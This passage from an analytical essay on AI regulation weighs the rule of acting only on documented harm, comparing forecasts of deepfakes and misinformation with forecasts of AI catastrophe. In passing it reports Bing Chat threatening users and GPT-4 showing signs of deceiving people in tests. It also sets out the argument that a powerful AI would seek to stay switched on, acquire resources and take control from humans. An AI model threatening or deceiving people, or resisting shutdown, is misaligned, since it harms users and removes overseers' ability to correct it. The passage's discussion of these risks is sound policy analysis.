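Other cases in the agency's study do not count against the rule. In 1956 Japanese officials identified Minamata disease, a severe and often fatal form of mercury poisoning, and attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The government neither stopped the pollution nor banned people from eating the contaminated fish, and the company went on using the process responsible until 1968. The rule would have allowed the government to act in 1956, since the harm was already documented, but the government chose to protect industrial growth.

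The agency acknowledges that its collection also has a selection problem. Most of its cases are correct warnings that governments ignored, so they can't show how often warnings prove right. To fill this gap, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a danger that did not exist. They found only four false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

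That conclusion is too strong. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms, not a list of warnings, so four in 88 is not the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Some of the other 84 were alarms that no government had acted on, and the evidence on others is still unsettled. The count does show that opponents of precaution have often chosen bad examples.

The agency recommends acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" instead of requiring proof. This standard requires more than a bare possibility of harm but less than documented harm, and the leaded petrol warnings would have met it easily. In 2013 the agency named information and communication technologies among those to which governments should apply the precautionary principle.

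Casper and colleagues give several reasons to expect evidence about AI to be late as well. Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different language, and researchers need much more careful studies to detect this.

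A third difficulty is that a good safety record may only mean that the disaster hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers readier to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar disaster. The shuttle is a slightly odd example for them, though, because the engineers had warnings about that particular vehicle, which are better evidence than a general worry about a powerful technology.

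The demand for evidence can also be used against the harms critics. Casper and colleagues quote Zoe Lofgren, a member of the US Congress, who opposed a California safety bill in 2024 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, who said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called regulating it a solution in search of a problem. Bender and Gebru have spent years trying to get governments to take that discrimination seriously. If they used Lofgren's argument to dismiss catastrophe forecasts, they would have trouble explaining why Helberg couldn't use it to dismiss discrimination by AI.

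Years after the first forecasts, the evidence is still patchy. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images as well-documented harms, but most of the documentation is incident reports. They found few population studies and little agreement among experts about how common AI-enabled extortion and sabotage are. Victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment. A government that promised in 2018 to wait for a measured effect before acting on deepfake sabotage would arguably still be waiting.

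Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too soon may entrench a policy that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not recommend early action or any other policy. But their account undermines one attraction of the documented-harm rule, which is that waiting seems safe and neutral.

Some developers already act on less evidence than the rule requires. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. The developers could not point to a victim or to a clear demonstration that the models could give such help. The rule applies only to governments, so these voluntary decisions did not break it. A government that ordered the same safeguards on the same evidence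 would have broken it, and it is not obvious why the order would be less reasonable.

### Regulations that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it strengthens the case for process regulation, because a government that knows little about a risk has more reason to make companies report on it.

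They list fifteen measures of this kind, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent experts, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, also calls for developers to do reporting that would generate evidence.

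This gives believers in the documented-harm rule a reasonable way to improve their position. They can say that a duty to report is not a restriction, keep the rule for anything stronger, and require companies to look for harm instead of waiting for it to come to light. The law could then require developers to document their training data, as Bender and colleagues demanded. It could also require companies to keep records of their customers, as in the imaginary 2020 measure, but that measure's other requirement, cutting off customers who misuse the software, would still be justified only after documented harm.

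Casper and colleagues admit that reports can lead to stricter regulation later, which companies may fear. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from information about the products it uses. They are less convincing when they call the burden of registration "practically negligible" next to the large-scale risks of AI, because the size of those risks is one of the things governments are supposed to learn from the reports.

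### The trade-off in numbers

Whether stronger measures are worth taking early depends on quantities that the documented-harm rule leaves out. Let *p* be the probability that a forecast is true, *H* the total harm if it is true and nobody acts, and *C* the burden of acting, measured in the same units as the harm. Action prevents a share *e* of the harm still to come. A share *d* of the harm happens before anyone has documented it.

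Suppose the forecast is true. A government that acts early prevents *e·H*. One that waits can reduce only the harm that is left, so it prevents *e·(1−d)·H*. Early action therefore prevents *e·d·H* more than waiting does. The government pays *C* sooner or later in either case, so the cost cancels out. If the forecast is false, early action wastes *C* and waiting costs nothing. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities, acting early is better when

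*p·e·d·H* > (1−*p*)·*C*

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | *p* | *e* | *d* | *H* | *C* | Gain from acting early | Expected waste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 4 | Act |
| Unlikely harm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 9 | Wait |
| Likely harm, quickly documented | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 3.6 | 4 | Wait |
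| Unlikely harm, documented too late | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 9 | Wait |
| Unlikely catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 9 | Act |
| Unlikely catastrophe, costly action | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 45 | Wait |

For a harm of 100, half of which happens before anyone documents it, the break-even probability is 40 per cent. Above that level, a government does worse on average by waiting for proof, even though acting early means it will sometimes respond to a false alarm. This is the best general reason to think the documented-harm rule is false, because the rule makes a government wait whether the forecast has a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of being true.

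Waiting becomes more attractive when harm is documented quickly. If only a fifth of the harm happens before anyone notices, waiting is slightly better even at a probability of 60 per cent. Reporting requirements like those Casper and colleagues recommend would therefore reduce the harm done while waiting for documentation, because people would notice it sooner.

The formula assumes that action costs the same and works equally well at either date, which is doubtful. Collingridge expected control to become more expensive and less effective with time, and if he was right, the formula understates the case for acting early. The danger Bengio and colleagues mention, that an ineffective policy becomes entrenched, is a reason to wait. Suppose an early, badly designed law would prevent 10 per cent of a harm of 100, while a better law passed later would prevent 30 per cent of the 50 that remained.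 The early law would prevent 10 and the later one 15, so if passing the first blocks the second, the government should wait even if it is certain that the forecast is true.

For the unlikely catastrophe, *d* is 1 because the whole harm arrives before anyone can document it, so a government that waits for documentation prevents none of it. Human extinction is the extreme example, since nobody would survive to document it. Changing *d* alone raises the gain from early action from 1.5 to 3, which is still less than the expected waste of 9. But the harm is also ten times as large, which raises the gain to 30, well above the waste. Together, the two changes lower the probability at which early action becomes worthwhile from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent.

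### From deepfakes to catastrophe

That result depends on a made-up probability of 10 per cent, so it doesn't by itself justify acting on catastrophe forecasts. Suppose someone claims instead that the harm would be a million and that its probability is one in ten thousand. The gain from acting early is again 30, and the expected waste is about 10. A person could justify almost any precaution by imagining ever larger disasters, without learning anything about the world. If the precaution cost 50 instead of 10, waiting would be better again, and halting the development of AI would presumably cost far more than making a company keep records of its customers.

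Step 6 is therefore correct but modest. If the documented-harm rule is false, a lack of documented harm is not a sufficient reason to dismiss a forecast of catastrophe. There may still be other good reasons to dismiss it, since the mechanism may be implausible or the proposed action may not work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that it makes no sense to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Casper and colleagues quote this as part of the movement for evidence-based policy, but this objection differs from the documented-harm rule. It concerns whether anyone can estimate *p*, and refuting the rule does not answer it.

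Refuting the documented-harm rule also doesn't give anyone a positive reason to believe in catastrophe. Somebody might predict that novels written by AI will cause a famine. The lack of documented harm alone doesn't refute that prediction, but there is still no reason to prepare for a famine. People who forecast extinction have to supply their own evidence and mechanism, and other people's correct forecasts about deepfakes are at best a small part of that evidence.

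Pointing out that a forecast came true also doesn't justify step 4. In the example of the unlikely harm, waiting was the right choice at a probability of 10 per cent, yet in one such case out of ten the harm will occur and people will say that the government should have listened. They will be wrong unless the evidence at the time supported a higher probability. A forecast can also be accurate about a harm that no available measure would have reduced. Similarly, the fact that the swine flu epidemic American officials feared in 1976 never came doesn't by itself show that they were foolish to prepare for it. Whether a government should have restricted text generators in 2020 depends on what people had reason to believe at the time.

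Someone who gives up the documented-harm rule can also adopt a more lenient one. A government might, for instance, act on a forecast only when there is a precursor harm or a convincing demonstration of the capability. The forecasts about sexual deepfakes and bulk synthetic text would pass that test, but a forecast of human extinction might not.

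## The case that these forecasts differ in kind from forecasts of catastrophe

If the harms critics never accepted the documented-harm rule, refuting it does not weaken their position. They can argue that anyone could have foreseen the harms they predicted, that nobody can foresee extinction in the same way, and that a government may therefore act on their forecasts and ignore forecasts of extinction. This defence works only if foreseeability was the critics' standard and the two kinds of forecast differ enough to justify treating them so differently.

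### Did the critics ever hold the rule?

The critics' most careful work suggests that they did not think only documented harm justifies action. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to prevent foreseeable harm, and most of their advice concerns decisions made before a model exists. They advised researchers to assess the financial cost and environmental impact before choosing a line of research, and to write down who might suffer from a model's errors or misuse. They also wanted the field to back away from ever larger language models, though they acknowledged that progress in language models had improved speech recognition, which provides captions for Deaf people. They replied that there were other ways to improve captions, and that if large models proved essential, developers might watermark synthetic text so that people could detect it. They were willing to put a benefit to Deaf people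 at risk to prevent harms that were mostly still to come, which someone who required documented harm would be unlikely to do.

Bender still holds something like this view. Her Oxford encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it vitally important to test AI systems rigorously, even "severely", before anyone uses them. In May 2026 she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She was objecting that the companies lack good grounds for their claims, not that the harm hasn't happened yet.

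Other passages fit less well. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat, rather than the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". That comes close to the rule, but in the same article they predicted that reliable sources would get harder to find the longer synthetic text kept spreading, and they urged policymakers to consult research on AI's risks as well as its harms.

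A passage quoted in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* calls AI systems that cause "demonstrated harms" more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". This is a bad argument, because a hurricane still out at sea can be more dangerous than a leaking roof. Even so, the passage only ranks the dangers and doesn't recommend that governments wait.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore mostly wrong. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that the critics objected in 2023 to the attention that speculative risks were receiving. Someone can make that objection and still support precautions against harms that haven't happened yet but that there is good reason to expect.

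The critics can't rely on foreseeability alone, though, because people who forecast catastrophe also think they are foreseeing something. The critics need a test that accepts forecasts of deepfakes but excludes forecasts like that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Hinton, who agrees that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention, but considers machines much smarter than humans a more serious threat.

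### "If" and "then"

During an earlier dispute about the ethics of nanotechnology, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end with an urgent duty (*If and Then*, 2007). If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepted that. But without the "if", the claim becomes that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

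He thought such arguments waste ethical concern, which is scarce. While ethicists worried about machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already changing patients' movements and moods by switching on implanted electrodes. He contrasted such arguments with concern about global warming, where people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and where the forecast didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

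An AI version of this reasoning is that if someone builds a superintelligent machine, it may kill everyone, so laboratories must stop training models now. Gebru objects when journalists use this sort of reasoning on her. She told Duran that when she says magical machine gods don't exist, they ask how she knows, and she replies that she is not the person they should be asking. Nordmann made the same point about the burden of proof when he criticized, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that people ought to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as evidence.

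Nordmann was right about the inference, but his example was a prospect that he found incredible and others later took seriously. By 2024, Häggström reports, people in and around the leading AI companies were increasingly predicting that AI would rival humans for control of the world within ten years. Ethicists who discuss only the futures they find credible can miss one that turns out to need discussing.

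Nordmann also had a better test, which is whether a vision of the future underlies research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence passes because several rich companies say they are building it. People may therefore reasonably ask what these companies are trying to do and whether they should be doing it, as Gebru does, although passing the test doesn't make extinction likely.

The claim that concern is scarce also needs evidence. Häggström cites Grunewald's analysis, which found that attention and funding for the nearer harms of AI rose during 2023, after the open letters about catastrophe. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered worries about catastrophe gave more support to work on the nearer harms. Both studies are preliminary, and many other events in AI in 2023 could also explain the rise, but the studies make it hard to be confident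 that one worry crowds out the other.

Armin Grunwald, another German philosopher (not the Grunewald of the analysis), replied to Nordmann that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. He agreed that such speculation isn't applied ethics and called it explorative philosophy. This is a large concession, since legislatures mostly want applied ethics. A stronger reply is that attention, like precaution, should depend on the stakes as well as the odds.

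Nordmann's contrast with global warming suggests dividing foreseeability into features that people can check separately. Five might distinguish the critics' forecasts: the harm has a precursor, people have seen each step of the mechanism, someone identifiable can be held responsible, anyone can check the forecast within a few years, and the remedy is modest enough to be useful even if the forecast is wrong. These features can be tested on the forecasts about sexual deepfakes, misinformation, the exploitation of data workers and content pollution. The early papers did not predict the exploitation of data workers, so the forecast here is that an existing practice would grow with the industry.

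### A precursor harm

Sexual deepfakes had a clear precedent in the real intimate pictures that people were already circulating without consent. Researchers were already discussing the exploitation of data workers ten years before the paper on stochastic parrots appeared. Bender cites a 2011 article by Fort, Adda and Cohen about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for hiring people to do small tasks such as labelling images.

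Propaganda is an old precursor of misinformation, but the wider loss of trust that Chesney and Citron feared had only a weak precursor in politicians' cries of "fake news". Content pollution resembles spam, but Bender and colleagues cited no earlier case of software learning from other software's output.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why precedent matters. Most estimates of risk are inductive. A forecaster picks a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and counts how often the event occurred. To estimate the risk of an accident, an insurer might use drivers in the same city. A different choice of class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which is tolerable for pricing a policy. For extinction by AI, the reference classes people have tried include the extinction of animal species, the industrial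 revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

They admit, however, that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct reference class. They imagine a spectrum that runs from coin tosses to car accidents, then to geopolitical events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, and then to extinction by AI. A deepfake that changes the result of an election belongs somewhere near the geopolitical events, far from car accidents.

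The precursor test also divides the forecasts of catastrophe. The forecast that terrorists will use AI to start a deadly epidemic has a precursor in every past epidemic, but the forecast that AI will take control away from humans has none.

### A mechanism that people have seen at work

By 2018 people had seen every step in how sexual deepfakes were made and shared, and they had seen just as clearly how low-paid data labour worked. The forecasts of misinformation and content pollution each depended on a last step that nobody had yet seen. No one had seen a model's propaganda persuade a reader, or enough synthetic text online to degrade a later model trained on it.

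Häggström sets out the equivalent chain for catastrophe:

1. People can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world.
2. They can do so fairly soon.
3. Unless they take great care, the machine's goals will conflict with human welfare.

For the first claim he relies on an argument about evolution, which produced the human brain by a crude process of trial and error and is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence. His main support for the third is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. There was some direct evidence as well. In tests, GPT-4 had shown signs that it could deceive people. (More recent incidents with AI agents come up later.)

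The forecast of catastrophe resembles the 2020 misinformation forecast in that both infer future harm from laboratory tests, but its inference is much longer. Synthetic propaganda is one familiar step away from a persuaded reader, whereas a great deal would have to happen between a chatbot deceiving someone in a test and humans losing control.

The probability of a forecast falls quickly as it depends on more unseen steps. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, a forecast with one such step is 70 per cent likely to be true and a forecast with five is about 17 per cent likely. That is still well above zero, and the probability of a disaster would be higher if several routes led to it.

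A good theory can make up for missing precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of asteroids. Scientists have never observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say no such theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people would lose control of it. They seem right, but the critics who warned of generative AI's early harms had no such theory either. Chesney and Citron's account of how lies spread on social media was sensible, but nobody could have used it to calculate the chance that a deepfake would decide an election.

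Häggström complains that critics of catastrophe forecasts rarely explain which part of the argument is wrong. Bender's answer is that if language models are only stochastic parrots, better ones bring nobody closer to a machine that thinks. If she is right, Häggström's second claim is in doubt. He replies that such positions get harder to defend as models behave more intelligently. Bender's argument may also be irrelevant, since a system could do enormous damage without understanding anything in her sense.

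### Someone to answer for the harm

When a man makes a deepfake of a woman he knows, he can be prosecuted if the police can find him, and there is usually also a website that hosted the result. Data workers can name the company that underpaid them, although it may be a subcontractor. It is harder to hold people responsible for misinformation, because some of them are foreign agents whom no court can reach. It is almost impossible to do so for content pollution, because thousands of people each add a little synthetic text to the web, and hardly any of them does noticeable harm alone.

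The critics' own work weakens this difference, because it implies that many present harms also lack a person who can properly be held responsible. Bender and colleagues thought synthetic text dangerous partly because it can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Five years later, Bender drew on four reasons the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave for why computers obscure responsibility: many people have a hand in any system, software licences deny liability, everybody accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the machine. Bender also borrows Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". When a self-driving test car crashes, the safety driver takes the blame and shields the company from it, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact to protect the passengers.

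Forecasts of catastrophe largely meet the half of the test that concerns who would be responsible, because only a few well-known companies could build the kind of machine that Hinton fears. But no court could hold those companies to account after human extinction. The lack of a legal remedy afterwards is a reason to impose duties on them beforehand. It doesn't make the disaster less likely, just as an earthquake is no less likely because nobody is to blame for it.

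### A forecast that anyone can check

The forecasts about sexual deepfakes and data workers could be checked within a few years, because researchers can count deepfakes and interview workers. Researchers can also estimate how much of the web is AI-generated, though it is harder to establish whether people now struggle to find reliable information. The forecast about election misinformation is the hardest of the four to check because it had no deadline. A forecast of extinction is harder still, since nobody could ever confirm it.

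A forecaster who has neither data nor a theory can only ask people to trust their record. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median for superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero, and few people changed their minds.

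Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whose forecasts of very unlikely events to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability and another who is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second forecaster overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and their scores barely differ even on those events.

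If *ε* is her floor of 0.01, the average gap between their scores under the usual logarithmic scoring rule is on the order of *ε*², or 0.0001, while the variance of the scores is about 0.1. Detecting such a small gap through that much noise takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

That number applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the noise cancels out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand are enough. So it should be possible, with effort, to find out who is good at judging rare events. But their record would cover events like floods and coups, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those carries over to superintelligent AI.

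Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that assigning probabilities even to rare or unique events is useful and can help with policy. One reason to agree with her is that governments cannot avoid judging the odds, since a government that ignores the risk of extinction is treating it as small. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

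Their best argument is that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to publish the weights of their models, it owes those companies a better explanation than a guessed number. But how good the explanation has to be depends on how much the government is asking of the companies.

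### A modest remedy

The critics' forecasts do best on this test. Decent pay for data workers is worth having whatever happens to AI, and developers who document their training data make their models easier to audit. A platform that has to remove intimate fakes will probably get better at removing real intimate pictures posted without consent. Labels and watermarks would help developers keep synthetic text out of later training data, but they would do less about misinformation because propagandists have good reason to leave labels off.

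Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar standard for policy on extinction risk. They want governments to choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates of that risk and do some good even if it is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development on these grounds.

However, either camp can propose modest measures or ones that require large sacrifices. If the whole field had followed the 2021 call to back off from ever larger models, people would have gone without much of what language models have done since. The 2023 open letter called for outside audits and legal liability as well as a pause. A government that cared about modesty would consider what people would have to give up under each measure, and could largely ignore which camp had suggested it.

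### Degree or kind?

The table adds society-wide loss of trust, the most ambitious of the critics' claims, and uses loss of human control to stand for catastrophe.

| Forecast | Precursor harm | Mechanism seen | Someone to answer for it | Checkable within a few years | Modest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Exploitation of data workers | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
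| Misinformation | Yes | In part | Sometimes | In part | In part |
| Content pollution | Weak | In part | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Society-wide loss of trust | Weak | Very little | No | Hardly | In part |
| Loss of human control to AI | None | Very little | Only beforehand | No | Some proposals |

There is no gap between the last row and all the others, as there would be if the forecasts differed in kind. Loss of trust is closer to loss of control than to sexual deepfakes. A critic who dismisses the forecast of catastrophe because it has no good precursor should also doubt the claim that deepfakes will destroy people's trust in evidence.

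Differences of degree can still be very important. A government has good reason to treat sexual deepfakes as far more predictable than a machine takeover, and to want much stronger evidence before paying for an expensive precaution against a takeover. But it has no reason to ignore the possibility of a takeover entirely.

Insisting on a precursor would also be a mistake, because every new kind of harm lacks one the first time it happens. Nordmann himself discusses Günther Anders, a philosopher who recognised in the 1960s that nuclear weapons had made it possible for humans to wipe themselves out at any moment. That had no precedent, but well-tested physics, two ruined cities and growing stockpiles were plenty of evidence for it. The case for catastrophe from AI is weaker than the case for nuclear catastrophe was, mainly because much less of the mechanism is known.

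The word "foreseeable" therefore needs a definition. In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonable person would have anticipated. That test suits familiar hazards such as wet floors, but it gives little guidance when experts who have argued for months still disagree by a factor of a hundred. Hindsight also makes it tempting to call foreseeable whichever predictions came true. Chesney and Citron, for example, predicted sexual deepfakes in the same article as blackmail, stolen elections and a market for round-the-clock alibi services.

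A fairer test would require forecasters to state in advance each step by which the harm would occur, the evidence for that step, and what would prove them wrong. In 2018 the forecast about sexual deepfakes could have passed this test, but the one about elections would have failed until it included a deadline. Forecasts of catastrophe would face the same test, and their results could change from year to year as researchers found evidence for or against particular steps.

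## The case for waiting for documented harm

A forecaster can describe every step of a mechanism and still be wrong, and a government that acts on forecasts will hear many of them. People who would rather wait for documented harm have to show that governments do worse over the years by acting on forecasts than by waiting, which could be true even if the harms critics weren't foolish. They argue that forecasts are less reliable than they sound, early laws often miss their target, and the downsides of restriction are easy to overlook. In terms of the early-action inequality, they think most people overestimate *p* and *e* and underestimate *C*.

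### Cheap forecasts and hidden costs

Forecasting a harm takes almost no effort, and forecasters rarely face consequences for being wrong. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 documents and found 378 ethical issues. He argued that some of these worries had spread through "citation chains", in which each author cites an earlier one for a risk and hardly anybody tests it. He traced the claim that language models help people make pathogens to its origin and found only a handful of experiments, which were too weak to show that the models helped more than a search engine.

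Some of his examples have held up better than others. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make biological weapons. He also thought people worried too much about carbon emissions, because a model emits less than a human doing the same task. The comparison is poor because a writer who loses a commission to a model still heats a home, so those emissions continue. But he was right that repetition can make a risk look better supported than it is. A legislature that acted on every worry in such a list would do badly. With the invented figures used earlier for an unlikely harm, acting early on a hundred such forecasts would leave the public 750 units worse off.

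The fullest defence of waiting, *Permissionless Innovation* by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014), predates all of these forecasts. Thierer argued that people should be free to try out new technologies without asking officials first. He proposed very nearly the documented-harm rule, that policymakers should not restrict a technology's use "without clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm".

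Thierer's main reason is that restrictions also harm people, and nobody sees that harm. A person hurt by a new product can complain to a newspaper, but nobody knows who would have benefited from a product that its inventor gave up on. His example is the early internet, where the rules prohibited commercial use until 1989. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. Online shops, search engines and blogs followed once the authorities dropped the restriction, and only then could anyone see what it had prevented.

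This shows that the downsides of a restriction can stay hidden for years, but it's an odd example of precaution. ARPAnet was a government network for government business, and Thierer names no predicted harm that the restriction was meant to prevent. His worry about nuclear power is more relevant. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says precautionary regulation has all but eliminated it.

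Thierer also thinks that alarm itself does damage. He blames a decade of panic about sexual predators on the internet for making people suspicious of any man near children. He warns of a "risk mismatch", in which people neglect serious dangers because they are paying attention to imaginary ones. Gebru now makes the same complaint about forecasts of extinction. Thierer made it about fears for online privacy and safety, and he would presumably have made it about some of Gebru's forecasts too.

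Yet even Thierer doesn't hold the strict rule. Later in the book he accepts that American law has sometimes restricted a technology in advance, when the possible harm was extreme and physical. In an interview published by the Manhattan Institute, he made an exception for inventions that will do serious harm, such as a drug with dangerous side effects. Regulators look for those side effects before the drug goes on sale, so his exception allows action on a forecast backed by tests. In the R Street interview he said that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

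Few of the forecasts in this dispute would meet all five conditions. Sexual deepfakes were probable, tangible and immediate, and victims can rarely get the pictures back, but Thierer would be unlikely to call them catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether it is probable or near. A government that required all five conditions would wait in both cases.

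The view still has followers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article from Harvard Law School's journals, cites Thierer for a milder version. It accepts that legislating is sometimes sensible, but holds that more often the instinct to legislate "outruns its justification".

### Critics who believe the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech who is himself critical of the industry, distrusts early warnings for a different reason. He thinks many critics of technology accept companies' boasts that a product will transform the world, but predict that the change will be ruinous. He calls this "criti-hype", criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and helps to spread it.

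*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems that cannot do what their makers claim, shows how criti-hype can lead to a bad law. In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The software doesn't work well enough for that, because people don't all express emotions in the same way. A law based on his worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it to reject job applicants. The law would also support the vendors' claim that the software can read emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act similarly concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners redirected attention to the harm the software was doing.

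This is a good argument against badly targeted laws, but a government can pass well-targeted ones early. It could require vendors to prove that the software works before selling it to employers, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* itself argues for strict regulation, including decisions never to deploy some systems.

The charge of criti-hype applies to some early forecasts more than others. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* directs it at the 2023 open letter and sides with Bender and Gebru. That is mostly fair, since many of the harms Bender and Gebru predicted would arise because language models are worse than their makers claim. But their forecast about extremist recruitment assumed a model good enough to pass for a crowd of believers. Chesney and Citron assumed, much as an enthusiast would have, that deepfakes would soon be convincing and easy to make.

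Vinsel's record as a sceptic is mixed. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2023), he told managers that early stories about a new technology are "almost always wrong", and that both OpenAI's chief executive and the signatories of the open letter were promoting feverish visions. Language models have since improved much faster than his readers would have expected. He also quoted Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The second half of that law is a reason to take some forecasts more seriously.

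Vinsel criticises what academics choose to study, but he doesn't tell governments to wait. In Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises Vinsel's complaint that academics write about "barely existing" technologies, which bring citations and grants, and neglect the ordinary software that makes people's lives worse today. Selwyn mostly agrees, though he sees some value in watching for new threats. Vinsel's advice to managers was precautionary. He told them to set rules for generative AI before their staff began using it, and to limit what company data staff could enter.

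### What does a model add?

Somebody who doubts a forecast can ask how much harm the technology would add to what people already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this question into a test. It defines marginal risk as how much models with published weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

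*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the test's six steps. Applied to the forecast that extremists would fill a forum with synthetic members, they might go like this:

1. Specify the threat. A small group runs a downloaded model to make its forum look busy.
2. Work out the existing risk. Such groups already write their own posts, and one member can run ten accounts.
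3. Look at existing defences. Moderators and hosting companies already shut such forums down.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. Does a group with the model recruit more people than it would without one?
5. Ask how hard the extra risk is to defend against. Perhaps moderators can't tell synthetic members from real ones.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty, including how much newcomers care about the size of the crowd.

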